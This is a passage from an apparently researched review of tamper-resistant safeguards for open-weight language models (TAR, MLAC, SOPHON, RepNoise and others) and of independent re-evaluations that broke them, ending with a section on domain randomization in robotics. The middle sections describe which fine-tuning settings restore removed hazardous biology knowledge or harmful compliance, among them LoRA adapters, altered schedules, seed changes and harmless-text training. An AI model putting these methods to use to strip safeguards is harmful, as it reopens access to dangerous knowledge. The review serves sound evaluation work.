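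The basic run was the closest to a new sample from the simulated runs, since it differed only in having a length outside the sampled range. The safeguard held, with accuracy at 25%. Lowering the learning rate, also to a value outside its sampled range, raised accuracy to 60%. Both changes went beyond the simulated values by a factor of about eight to ten, so the distance from those values did not predict the outcome.

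Changes to settings that training never varied also gave mixed results. New batch sizes, a warmup and two of the three new optimizers made almost no difference. Adadelta recovered part of the knowledge, warm restarts recovered more, and adapters recovered nearly all of it. Research on reinforcement learning suggests that a new category should be harder to generalise to than a new value on a familiar scale. But in biology, a familiar optimizer at a lower learning rate did far more damage to the safeguard than schedule-free AdamW, which training never included.

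Training on the held-out dataset gave the most encouraging result. It raised the accuracy of four models with other safeguards to between 65% and 72% but left the TAR model at 24%. Training on harmless text alone raised the other four to between 57% and 68% and again left TAR at 24%. For biology, then, TAR's protection extended to text that no simulated run had used, provided that the optimizer, learning rates, schedule and batch size stayed the same.

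The result for SGD with Nesterov momentum is weaker evidence than the others. One of the four comparison models, which used an existing knowledge-removal method called LLMU, scored only 27% and 30% after the SGD runs, but at least 55% after every other run on the list. At such low learning rates, SGD may barely change the weights. The other three comparison models did fail after the SGD runs, so the test still provides some evidence.

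Small training steps may explain some of the failures in biology. A learning rate of 0.000002 produces smaller steps than any in the simulated runs, and warm restarts repeatedly lower the rate. The biology safeguard may therefore depend partly on attackers taking steps of about the simulated size. However, the chemistry model held up fairly well at 0.000002, scoring 27% and 30%, even though its simulated runs had used the same two higher rates as the biology model's. If step size is the explanation, it does not affect all safeguards made with the same recipe equally.

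A score near 25% is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the model still lacks the hazardous knowledge or that fine-tuning damaged it so badly that it can't answer any questions. The main results give general ability only before the attacks, so readers can't tell from them which happened. Either outcome would keep the attacker from getting hazardous knowledge from the model, but only the first would leave an ordinary developer with a working model.

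### Chemistry and cybersecurity

The chemistry and cybersecurity models had lower average scores after the attacks, at 27.1% and 28.6%, but their undefended scores were also much lower. The results are easier to compare as shares of the gap between guessing and the undefended score. On average, attackers recovered about 22% of that gap in biology, 9% in chemistry and 17% in cybersecurity. Their best runs recovered about 95%, 57% and 51%.

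Each of these models also trained against six simulated runs, which combined two learning rates with three recipes: hazardous text, harmless text, and harmless text followed by hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues did not test either model against training on a held-out hazardous dataset, because they could not obtain one of equal quality. The strongest positive finding in biology, that protection extends to new hazardous text, therefore has no counterpart in the other two domains.

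Runs with LoRA adapters were among the most damaging in all three domains, though in chemistry one full-parameter run did just as much damage. That run used the hazardous-then-harmless recipe at a learning rate of 0.00002 and reached 38%, while the same recipe at 0.00004 reached only 23%. The safeguards' training had included both learning rates and both kinds of text, but with the harmless text first. Because the results are so uneven, it is risky to predict the untested combinations from the tested ones.

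Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that robustness varied for adapters and for some learning rates outside the training distribution, which they attribute to the method's sensitivity to the attacks it samples. They still describe accuracy as near chance for "nearly all attacks". That is fair for chemistry, but in biology accuracy was well above chance in nearly a third of the runs.

### Runs longer than the simulated ones

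The developers' best evidence of generalisation is for run length. The basic test run was almost eight times as long as the longest simulated run, and biology accuracy stayed at chance.

An earlier version of the paper followed one attack for 1,000 steps, measuring the attacker's cross-entropy loss on hazardous text. The loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. At a loss of 7, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 1,100, far too low to produce coherent text. The same attack on the model safeguarded with LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to reduce the loss to a level at which hazardous knowledge often returns.

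To see whether the simulated runs caused this resistance, Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of the model with simulated runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then attacked each version for 1,000 steps with hazardous text that none had been trained against. Each version's loss stayed high for a while before dropping, and it tended to stay higher and for longer in versions trained with longer simulated runs.

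This is good evidence that simulating longer attacks makes the defence last longer, but weaker evidence about how much longer, because the experiment varied only one feature of training and measured loss instead of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a low loss often, but not always, accompanies a return of the knowledge. In the curves, the defence gives way later as the simulated runs get longer, with no sign of a length beyond which it becomes permanent. The method would therefore make an attack require more training. These curves already appeared in the earlier version, so a mistake in how the tests ordered their data may also have made them look better than they should.

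### The data-order error

Because the random seeds were overridden, the early tests of TAR shuffled the data only in orders that the simulated runs had also used. The order of the examples determines which gradient the optimizer follows at each step, which shapes the path the weights take. These tests therefore partly measured whether the safeguard could block paths it had already been trained against.

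The attacks were still new in other respects, such as their length and sometimes their optimizer. But the tests could not show whether the safeguard would withstand a change in data order, which every real user would make without thinking about it.

Tamirisa and colleagues released the first version of their paper in August 2024 and the fourth in February 2025. After they corrected an error, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied between random seeds.

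The earlier version ran attacks for 1,000 steps by default and 5,000 in some runs. It reported an average biology accuracy of 31.3% over 28 kinds of attack and described the safeguard as robust to attacks of 5,000 steps on held-out data. The final version runs each attack for 500 steps, reports 35.2% over 26 kinds of attack and no longer makes the claim about 5,000 steps. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the models and attack lists differ, but the reported average got worse even though the attacks became shorter.

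Averaging over three seeds fixes part of the problem, since the result no longer depends on a single shuffle, but it hides the best result an attacker could get by trying several seeds. If one seed restored accuracy to 70% and the other two left it at 30%, the average would be 43%, about what the biology model scored after Adadelta. Three runs that each reached 43% would have the same average, but the safeguard would be much better, because trying all three seeds would not get an attacker past 43%.

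### Refusal was harder to protect

The tests of the refusal safeguard were fewer and less informative. Its three simulated runs trained the model on harmful answers from one dataset of conversations, at learning rates of 0.000002, 0.00002 and 0.00004. All three used AdamW, 64 steps, no warmup, batches of 64 and full-parameter training.

The five test runs used another dataset, Toxic-DPO, which contains 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Each run went through the dataset ten times, or about 170 steps with batches of 32 and 340 with batches of 16. Three runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, which lies between two of the simulated values, and one of these added a short warmup. All five again used AdamW and trained every weight. The tests therefore did not cover new optimizers or adapters, although LoRA was the biology safeguard's biggest weakness.

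Tamirisa and colleagues then measured how often adversarial prompts drew out harmful answers:

| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Representation Rerouting is a defence against adversarial prompts that changes how a model represents harmful requests internally. It was the safest of the three models before fine-tuning and the least safe afterwards, so a model that behaves well at release may not resist tampering. TAR was the safest after fine-tuning, but its rate of harmful answers was less than nine percentage points below that of ordinary refusal training. Before fine-tuning, TAR gave harmful answers more than twice as often as the refusal-trained model. The developers say they did not prioritise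 behaviour before an attack, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

These tests can't show why the result was weaker. Every run changed the dataset, the batch size and the length together, and no run repeated a simulated setting on fresh data. The new dataset is a plausible cause, although new hazardous text alone had no effect on the biology safeguard. The difference between preserving a refusal and removing knowledge may also matter.

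### The cost in general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, excluding the subjects closest to each hazardous domain. The biology safeguard lowered the score from 67.3% to 54.7%, the chemistry safeguard from 68.2% to 56.5%, and the cybersecurity safeguard from 68.2% to 60.7%. Random guessing also scores about 25% on this test, so the biology model lost about 30% of its margin over guessing. The refusal safeguard lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 8.1 to 6.3.

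These losses are large enough that many developers would hesitate to release such a model. Giving tamper resistance less weight in training reduces the losses. In the earlier version, the biology model with a weight of 1 scored 62.5% on general ability and 40.8% on hazardous questions after the attacks. With a weight of 4, the scores were 54.9% and 31.3%.

A resistance score means little unless we also know how much general ability the safeguard removed. A version of SOPHON adapted to language models averaged 28.3% on hazardous biology after the same attacks, which suggests stronger resistance than TAR's 35.2%. But the adapted model scored only 27.2% on general ability, so an attacker had hardly any ability left to recover.

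The earlier version also tested whether a TAR model could still learn something harmless. After 800 steps on economics text, the biology model's economics score rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at 24.0%. The cybersecurity model's economics score rose from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity rose slightly, from 26.3% to 27.5%. These favourable results are the developers' most direct evidence on the average case, in which ordinary users adapt the model, but they cover only one harmless subject at one learning rate.

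### What MLAC's tests varied

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC with a search program instead of a fixed list of attacks. The program had 50 attempts to find the settings that best retrained the model to recognise gender. It could change the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and whether some layers stayed frozen. It could score its attempts on the full evaluation set, which gave it more information than a real attacker would have. The researchers repeated the search six times with different seeds and samples of data.

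This design tests the worst case more directly than an average over a list does, because the attacker keeps the best result. The best result the search found against MLAC on gender was near-random performance. By the same standard, TAR's biology score would be 68%.

The search covered little that was new, however. The tests ran for longer than the simulated attacks and froze some layers, a setting the simulated attacks had not varied. The simulated attacks used Adam, but the tests did not search over optimizers, and the attacker's biographies came from the same dataset as the defender's. MLAC's success therefore shows, for a very small model and a single task, that protection can extend to much longer runs and to other settings of the same basic procedure.

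### SOPHON and the optimizer it simulated

Deng and colleagues varied more settings in their tests of SOPHON. Their main experiment used an image classifier trained on ten easy categories of photograph. The forbidden task was CIFAR-10, which has ten other categories, so guessing scores 10%. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, a hundred times the simulated length, the protected model scored between 10.4% and 15.2%. An undefended model reached about 85% when the attacker trained all its weights, and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%.

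Many of the settings in these tests had already appeared in the simulation:

| Setting | Simulated | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam, Momentum, Nesterov, Adagrad, Adadelta |
| Learning rate | Five values from 0.000001 to 0.01 | Four of the same values, and 0.000005 |
| Batch size | Five values from 50 to 250 | The same five values |
| Method of tuning | Whole model, with the last layer either kept or started afresh | The same two methods, and training only a fresh last layer |
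| Data | Half of the forbidden dataset's training images | The other half |

The batch-size tests included no new batch sizes, and the one new learning rate lies between two simulated ones. Training only the last layer was new, but it is a weak attack, reaching just 44.5% even on the undefended model. Deng and colleagues also protected models against seven datasets, but they trained a separate safeguard for each one. Those experiments show that the method can work on several tasks, but not that a safeguard trained against one dataset resists another.

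That leaves the optimizer as the main test of generalisation. The table shows accuracy on the forbidden task after 20 passes through the data, and after 50 for the three optimizers that were still improving.

| Optimizer | After 20 passes | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10.6% | Not run |
| Nesterov | 10.4% | Not run |
| Adagrad | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam (simulated) | 50.2% | 75.6% |

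The safeguard held against Momentum and Nesterov, two optimizers not used in its training, but eventually failed against the one that was. This may be because Adam, Adagrad and Adadelta all adapt their own step sizes, while Momentum and Nesterov do not. If a safeguard works partly by leaving the attacker with very small gradients, an optimizer that enlarges small steps can compensate.

Deng and colleagues conclude that resistance "generalizes well to other optimizers", which is reasonable for the first few thousand steps. But the figures of 10.4% to 15.2% come from their default test, which used Momentum, one of the optimizers that the safeguard resisted best. An attacker who trained for long enough with Adam or Adadelta ended up with a better model than training from scratch would have produced. The developers count this as a partial success for the attacker and point out that it took 40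 to 50 passes through the data, whereas training from scratch converged in three or four.

At a learning rate of 0.01, which the simulation had included, the protected model averaged 39.2%, close to the undefended model's 41.9%. The standard deviation across seeds was about 35 points, so some runs must have succeeded while others failed. Deng and colleagues regard this learning rate as too high for normal fine-tuning, but an attacker could keep a run that worked.

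At the lowest learning rates, the protected model scored about 1%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A model can only be wrong that consistently if its answers still carry information about the right ones. This resembles the problem of swapped answers that MLAC's developers tried to prevent, and a test that checks only for low accuracy would miss it.

The developers' tests included almost no work on adapters. Deng and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with LoRA in which SOPHON stayed effective, but they give no figures and call for a fuller evaluation. In the assessment printed with the paper, the conference reviewers wrote that it was unclear how the results would generalise to training methods the developers had not tried.

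## What did independent tests find, and why did the safeguards give way?

Developers choose their own tests, so their results partly depend on which runs they thought to try. Qi and colleagues carried out the first large independent re-evaluation, released in December 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They tested TAR's biosecurity model and Rosati and colleagues' safeguard RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise without simulating fine-tuning. They used the published models and attacked them only by fine-tuning, the one kind of modification that both sets of developers had claimed their safeguards resisted.

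### Repeating the developers' own attacks

Their simplest test of TAR repeated the developers' attacks. They took three configurations from TAR's own test list (the basic run, one with smaller batches and one with a short warmup) and ran each five times for 1,000 steps, changing only the random seed. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In all three configurations, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%. The undefended model scores about 71% and guessing scores 25%, so these best runs recovered at least three quarters of what the safeguard had suppressed.

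The developers' figures all fell within the range of the new runs. Their reports were accurate but described one outcome of a process with widely varying results.

Each of the three attacks changes at most one setting besides length and data order. TAR therefore failed against attacks very similar to the ones it had trained on, without any new technique being needed.

RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers' code did not shuffle the training data, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. With shuffling turned on, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. Qi and colleagues also found that 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, and that the attack code wasted part of the training on predicting padding, the filler that makes examples equal in length. When they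 fixed these problems, they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after fine-tuning.

### Changing the trainer, the schedule and the data

TAR's developers had written their own trainer, the program that carries out fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the standard Hugging Face trainer, keeping the model, data and nominal settings the same. The attacks succeeded more often, and their results varied less between random seeds. Most people who fine-tune a model use standard software, so these results are probably closer to what would happen after release.

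A new learning-rate schedule had a clearer effect. With the same amount of computation, attacks restored the knowledge under nearly all random seeds, whereas the developers' schedules had worked for only some. Qi and colleagues also confirmed the developers' own finding that LoRA adapters largely defeat the safeguard. They objected to how the developers had averaged the results. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same text and only two used adapters, so the most effective type of attack made up 7% of the average.

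The developers had found that 500 steps of training on harmless text left hazardous accuracy at 24%. In the most informative test, Qi and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of text with the new schedule for twice as long, and accuracy largely recovered. The developers had almost always changed one setting at a time. This result shows why that can mislead, since a dataset that looks safe under one schedule may not be safe under another. However, the longer training may explain part of the difference.

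This test also suggests that the safeguard left the hazardous knowledge in the model's weights and made it inaccessible. If training had erased the knowledge, text that does not contain it could not have brought it back. A language model had sorted the passages into hazardous and harmless, so a few relevant ones may have slipped through, but they are unlikely to have restored most of the model's score on expert-level questions. RepNoise showed the same pattern, since 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

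An earlier version of the TAR model had given a more direct sign of this. It scored about 25% on the hazardous questions in the usual test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues asked them in the model's normal chat format and took the answers from its full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the fault to harmless training data that contained a lot of the biology they were trying to remove. They fixed it by cleaning the data and retraining the model. All the fine-tuning results above come from the corrected model.

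### Large early gradients

Qi and colleagues then examined the training curves to find out how TAR worked when it did. In the runs that TAR tended to resist, the gradients were extremely large for the first few steps and the attacker's loss shot up. They suspect that the large gradients changed the weights too much, damaging the model before it could relearn anything. If so, an attack that remained stable in its first steps should succeed, and they designed the new schedule to test this. With this schedule, the early spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

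A model with one weight shows how a safeguard can stop some runs without removing what they are looking for. Suppose the attacker's loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, w^2$$

where the attacker wants to reach w = 0 and c measures how sharply the loss curves. A gradient step of size α changes the weight from w to (1 − αc)w. With α = 1 and c = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the target. If the defender raises c to 3, each step multiplies the distance by −2, so the weight overshoots further every time and the loss explodes. But the target has not moved. With α = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by 0.7, and after ten steps less than 3% of it remains.

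AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so an unusually large gradient does not necessarily produce an unusually large step. The damage may have come from large steps, or the large gradients may be a symptom of sharp curvature, in which case even a step of normal size would do damage. The measurements that Qi and colleagues published are compatible with both explanations, and so is the success of the new schedule.

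Training might produce such a defence because all six of TAR's simulated runs started at the full learning rate. If the first few steps wreck the model, it will still perform badly at every later measuring point in all six runs. A defence that relies only on this full-rate start can therefore satisfy the whole objective, and none of the simulated runs penalises it for doing so.

Tamirisa and colleagues knew about this danger, which was one reason they chose to maximise entropy instead of cross-entropy. They report that in a 1,000-step attack on the finished model, the entropy of its predictions stayed close to the maximum for about 200 steps. They read this as clear evidence that the method works as intended. Qi and colleagues' explanation fits the same curve, because a model wrecked in the first steps of the attack also assigns all tokens about the same probability. The two explanations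 lead to different predictions for an attacker who avoids the early damage. If the safeguard had made the knowledge hard to relearn by any route, a different schedule should not have mattered so much.

The early-damage explanation also fits the developers' own successful attacks on the biology model with a low learning rate and with adapters. A new adapter has no effect on the model's output at first, so the first training steps change the model only a little. The explanation fits other results less well. A short warmup made no difference in the 500-step biology runs, and the chemistry safeguard held up fairly well at the low learning rate. The explanation also may not apply to other methods, since SOPHON may work in the opposite way, by leaving the attacker with very small gradients.

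### Does the safeguard hold for 500 steps?

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in the revised version of their paper by repeating one attack with five data orders, which confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary. But in all five runs the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps, and they report the same for nearly all their other attacks. Their revised claim covers 500 steps, so the reruns with new seeds do not contradict it.

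This is a fair reply to the finding about seeds. The accuracies that Qi and colleagues report all come from 1,000-step runs, so they don't directly show that the new schedule succeeds within 500 steps either. The reply is weaker against the other findings, because within the stated limit the safeguard is consistent across data orders but not across other settings. The developers' own 500-step runs with adapters, a low learning rate and warm restarts all recovered much of the knowledge.

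The limit is also low. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step run takes roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A current data-centre GPU that manages 400 trillion operations a second would finish it in less than 40 minutes. A safeguard that becomes unreliable after 500 steps therefore adds little computing time to an attack.

The model's general ability is probably low during those 500 steps, since Tamirisa and colleagues say in an appendix that it is low where their safeguard keeps accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack. Many of the older safeguards they tested for comparison left general ability high.

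Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measured models' safety and capability throughout an attack. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on four mixtures of biology text and tested them every 100 steps. Safety was the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong, and capability was its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiplied the two at each point and combined the products over the whole run, so a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

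The TAR model's safety score looked high at 0.917, but its capability score was 0.144. It ranked last of the eleven models, with a combined score of 0.145 in the results table (0.161 in the text). An undefended Llama model of the same size had a combined score of 0.316.

A safety score of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from picking letters at random. Random guessing would give a safety score of 0.75 and a capability score of about 0.25, for a combined score of about 0.19. The TAR model did worse than that, so it must often have failed to give a recognisable answer. Its high safety score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

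These scores support broad conclusions better than fine rankings. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions from each benchmark. Halving the batch size changed one undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between the best defended Llama model (0.321) and the undefended one. The text mixtures also came largely from TAR's own training and test sets, and every run trained all the weights with AdamW at one of TAR's simulated learning rates. The test therefore covers runs similar to those TAR's developers simulated and provides little evidence about new kinds of run.

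### How much ability the model had lost before any attack

Some of this damage was already present at release. The developers had reported a fall of about 13 percentage points on MMLU. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the corrected model without further fine-tuning. For each test, they tried two prompt formats and reported the better result.

| Test | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
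| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| *Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench)* | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| *Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI)* | 4.3% | 18.8% |

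The model kept most of its score on MMLU and lost nearly all of it on school mathematics. The test formats probably explain much of the difference. MMLU compares the probabilities the model gives to four letters, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The other ability tests require it to write out an answer, and its answers were often nonsense. The developers relied on a multiple-choice test, so they understated how much the safeguard damaged the model's abilities.

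The last two rows show that the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests in general. Training it to lack one kind of knowledge seems to have weakened the refusals it had learned earlier.

Answers to harmless biology questions also got worse. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by perplexity, which is lower when GPT-2, an older language model, can predict the text more easily. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4. Cleaning the training data had fixed the leak of hazardous knowledge, but the corrected model answered basic biology questions much less fluently.

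### TamperBench's search for the worst run

Qi and colleagues re-evaluated two safeguards in depth. Hossain and colleagues looked for general patterns with TamperBench, which covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless text, six fine-tune it on harmful examples, and one leaves the weights alone and optimizes artificial inputs while the model runs. They ran the forty-trial search for the most harmful result separately for each combination of a model and a kind of fine-tuning. The model could lose at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

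This limit addresses a problem in the TAR results. Without it, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. For example, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the search did not account for lost ability.

All 21 models failed under at least one attack. On the benchmark's scale of harmful compliance, which runs from 0 to 1, each model's worst result was above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had added special defences.

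The published TAR model, one of the five, did somewhat better than the rest. Its worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. After malicious fine-tuning, it still refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. A second automatic grader gave a larger difference, with average harmfulness of 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

But the TAR model had started with a score of only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. A more lenient grader that accepted other forms of answer raised its score to 24%, so most of the loss was not due to formatting. The harmfulness scale gives more points to specific and convincing answers, so a less able model will tend to score lower even when it complies. The higher refusal rate shows that some of TAR's advantage came from resistance,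 but it is unclear how much of the rest came from lost ability.

Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defences to three models, using the settings that each defence's paper recommended. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B. With Booster, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

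TAR's developers had worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only model on which TAR helped here. TAR's recommended settings may not suit other models, and different settings might have worked better on them. If so, anyone using TAR would have to retune it for each new model, which would be expensive.

TamperBench tests refusal, so it does not show whether knowledge removal withstands the same search. TAR's developers had found refusal harder to protect, and their strongest claims concern hazardous knowledge. The evidence from Qi and colleagues is more relevant to those claims.

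### Tuning a defence to a weak run

One experiment in TamperBench comes close to testing the central question directly. Several of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers than the ones in the benchmark, which might alone explain why they failed. Hossain and colleagues therefore defined a weak attack, which trained an adapter for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. They found the most damaging version of this attack on each undefended model, then searched for the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the most damaging attacks, this time against the tuned defences, both within the weak attack's limits and at full strength.

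Tuning helped against the weak attack. It lowered Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. It also lowered the score for a version of TAR from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also reduced the model's general ability less than the recommended settings did.

The search started again after tuning, so the attacker could choose settings other than those the defence had been tuned to, within the same limits. Protection extended to these new runs of the same general strength, and on Qwen3-8B hardly any of the new settings worked.

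The protection did not extend to stronger attacks. Under the full attack, every defence on every model scored at least 0.82, whether tuned or not. This attack allowed much longer runs and used only harmful examples, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. An attacker can easily do both. The weak attack is closer to the company-run fine-tuning service that Booster was built for, and the result on Qwen3-8B suggests that Booster can be useful there.

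### New optimizers and more data

Hossain and colleagues tested whether searching over more optimizers would find stronger attacks on an undefended Llama model, adding two optimizers to the usual AdamW. The best attacks still used AdamW and were no more harmful than before, with scores of about 0.63. Using a much larger set of harmful examples raised the best scores to around 0.7. The researchers concluded that AdamW was a reasonable default and used it in all the main fine-tuning attacks.

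That conclusion holds for ordinary models but may not extend to defended ones. AdamW removes ordinary refusals so easily that other optimizers can hardly do better. But TAR trains models against AdamW specifically, and in its developers' tests Adadelta recovered more of the biology knowledge than AdamW did. The optimizer that works best on an undefended model may be the one a safeguard has been trained to resist, so TamperBench may underestimate how badly some defences fail.

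Its results also show that a defence can fail even when the attack uses no new optimizer. All the main fine-tuning attacks used the optimizer that TAR had simulated. Differences from the simulated runs in data, length and often the use of adapters were enough to make the defence fail.

### Newer defences and the cost to attackers

The defences in these tests are mostly from 2024. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and SEAM and finds both susceptible to simple attacks. SEAM, the method from *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that changes involving no training have also defeated safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

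A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for several hundred steps.

Qi and colleagues allow that such safeguards may still make attacks harder in some cases, that later versions may improve, and that protection against accidental damage would count as progress. They compare the situation to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Researchers in that field have spent a decade publishing defences that others then broke with small changes to the attack. Qi and colleagues ask developers to search hard for failures within whatever limits they state for their safeguards.

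The safeguards do make attacks harder, but the measured extra work is small. An attacker may need to try several seeds, a different schedule or forty settings, which takes some skill and far less computing time than training a new model. The attacker also has to remove the safeguard only once, because anyone can then copy the modified weights. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance makes misuse harder at first but that attackers can eventually get around it. They add that a developer cannot recall a model once it is public, even if someone later breaks its safeguards.

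## When has randomized simulation prepared robots for conditions never simulated?

Safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning have failed against fine-tuning runs that differed little from the simulated ones. Robots trained in randomized simulations have a better record, and some have worked under conditions that no simulation included. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that if the simulations vary enough, a model trained only on them should work in the real world, which "may appear to the model as just another variation".

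Randomized simulation is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Jakobi, who added random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995 and achieved arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Two years later, Jakobi argued that a simulation can be as inaccurate or incomplete as you like, as long as the controllers trained in it work reliably in the simulation.

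Visual randomization varies what a camera sees, and dynamics randomization varies how things move. Errors in movement are harder to contain because a robot that pushes too hard has to continue from wherever it ends up, whereas a vision model that misjudges one image may still get the next one right.

The kind of variation that helps also differs between appearance and physics. Muratore and colleagues note that colour patterns never found on real objects have made object detectors more robust, but that no research suggests any benefit from impossible physics, such as negative masses. Developers usually randomize physical properties once per attempt at a task and then hold them fixed, so that a policy has time to infer them.

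### Locating objects from synthetic images

Tobin and colleagues trained neural networks to locate eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a cube, on a table. The training images came from a crude renderer and were not meant to look realistic. Every surface got a random flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. The program also varied the lights, moved the camera within a small box around its approximate real position, and added up to ten distractor objects.

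The researchers then took 480 photographs of real objects with a webcam. The average error was about 1.0 cm when the object stood alone, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid it. On simulated images, the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. These figures may slightly understate the typical error, because the researchers trained several networks for each object and reported the best. But the accuracy was good enough for a robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many in heavy clutter.

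Removing parts of the randomization showed which ones mattered. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Removing distractors from training barely changed the error on a lone object, which went from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm, but it raised the error with real distractors on the table from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Some variation in the distractors was enough to prepare a detector for new kinds of distractor. In another test, a robot using a detector trained with geometric distractors picked up a can of Spam from among food items the detector had never seen in nine of ten trials.

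Without randomization, a vision model can be accurate in simulation and still fail on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) later trained networks to estimate a cube's position and orientation. Without randomization, the average orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. A random guess would be off by about 127° on average, so nothing the network had learned about orientation carried over to real images. With randomization, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

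### Pushing a puck under randomized physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They randomized 95 physical quantities in the simulator, often over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms moved visibly differently when given the same commands.

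They compared four policies. One was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next, so it can retain information about how the arm and puck have behaved.

| Physics in training | What the policy could remember | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Internal state | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized | Last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
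| Randomized | Nothing | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Fixed | Nothing | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the biggest difference, raising the success rate of a policy without memory from zero to 67%. A policy with memory reached 89%, so memory seems to have helped further, but there were so few trials that chance could explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies with one quantity held fixed or left out. Success on the real arm fell to 64% when training used fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed interval between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Fixing the interval or omitting the noise therefore did more damage than fixing mass or friction, although timing and noise are less obvious things to randomize.

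The researchers tested a condition absent from training by attaching a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck. The packet made the puck slide more easily, and its contents changed how the puck touched the table. The recurrent policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as without the packet. Friction had varied by a factor of fifty in training, so the lower friction may have been within the sampled range, but no simulation had included a puck resting on a packet of chips.

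### OpenAI's robot hand

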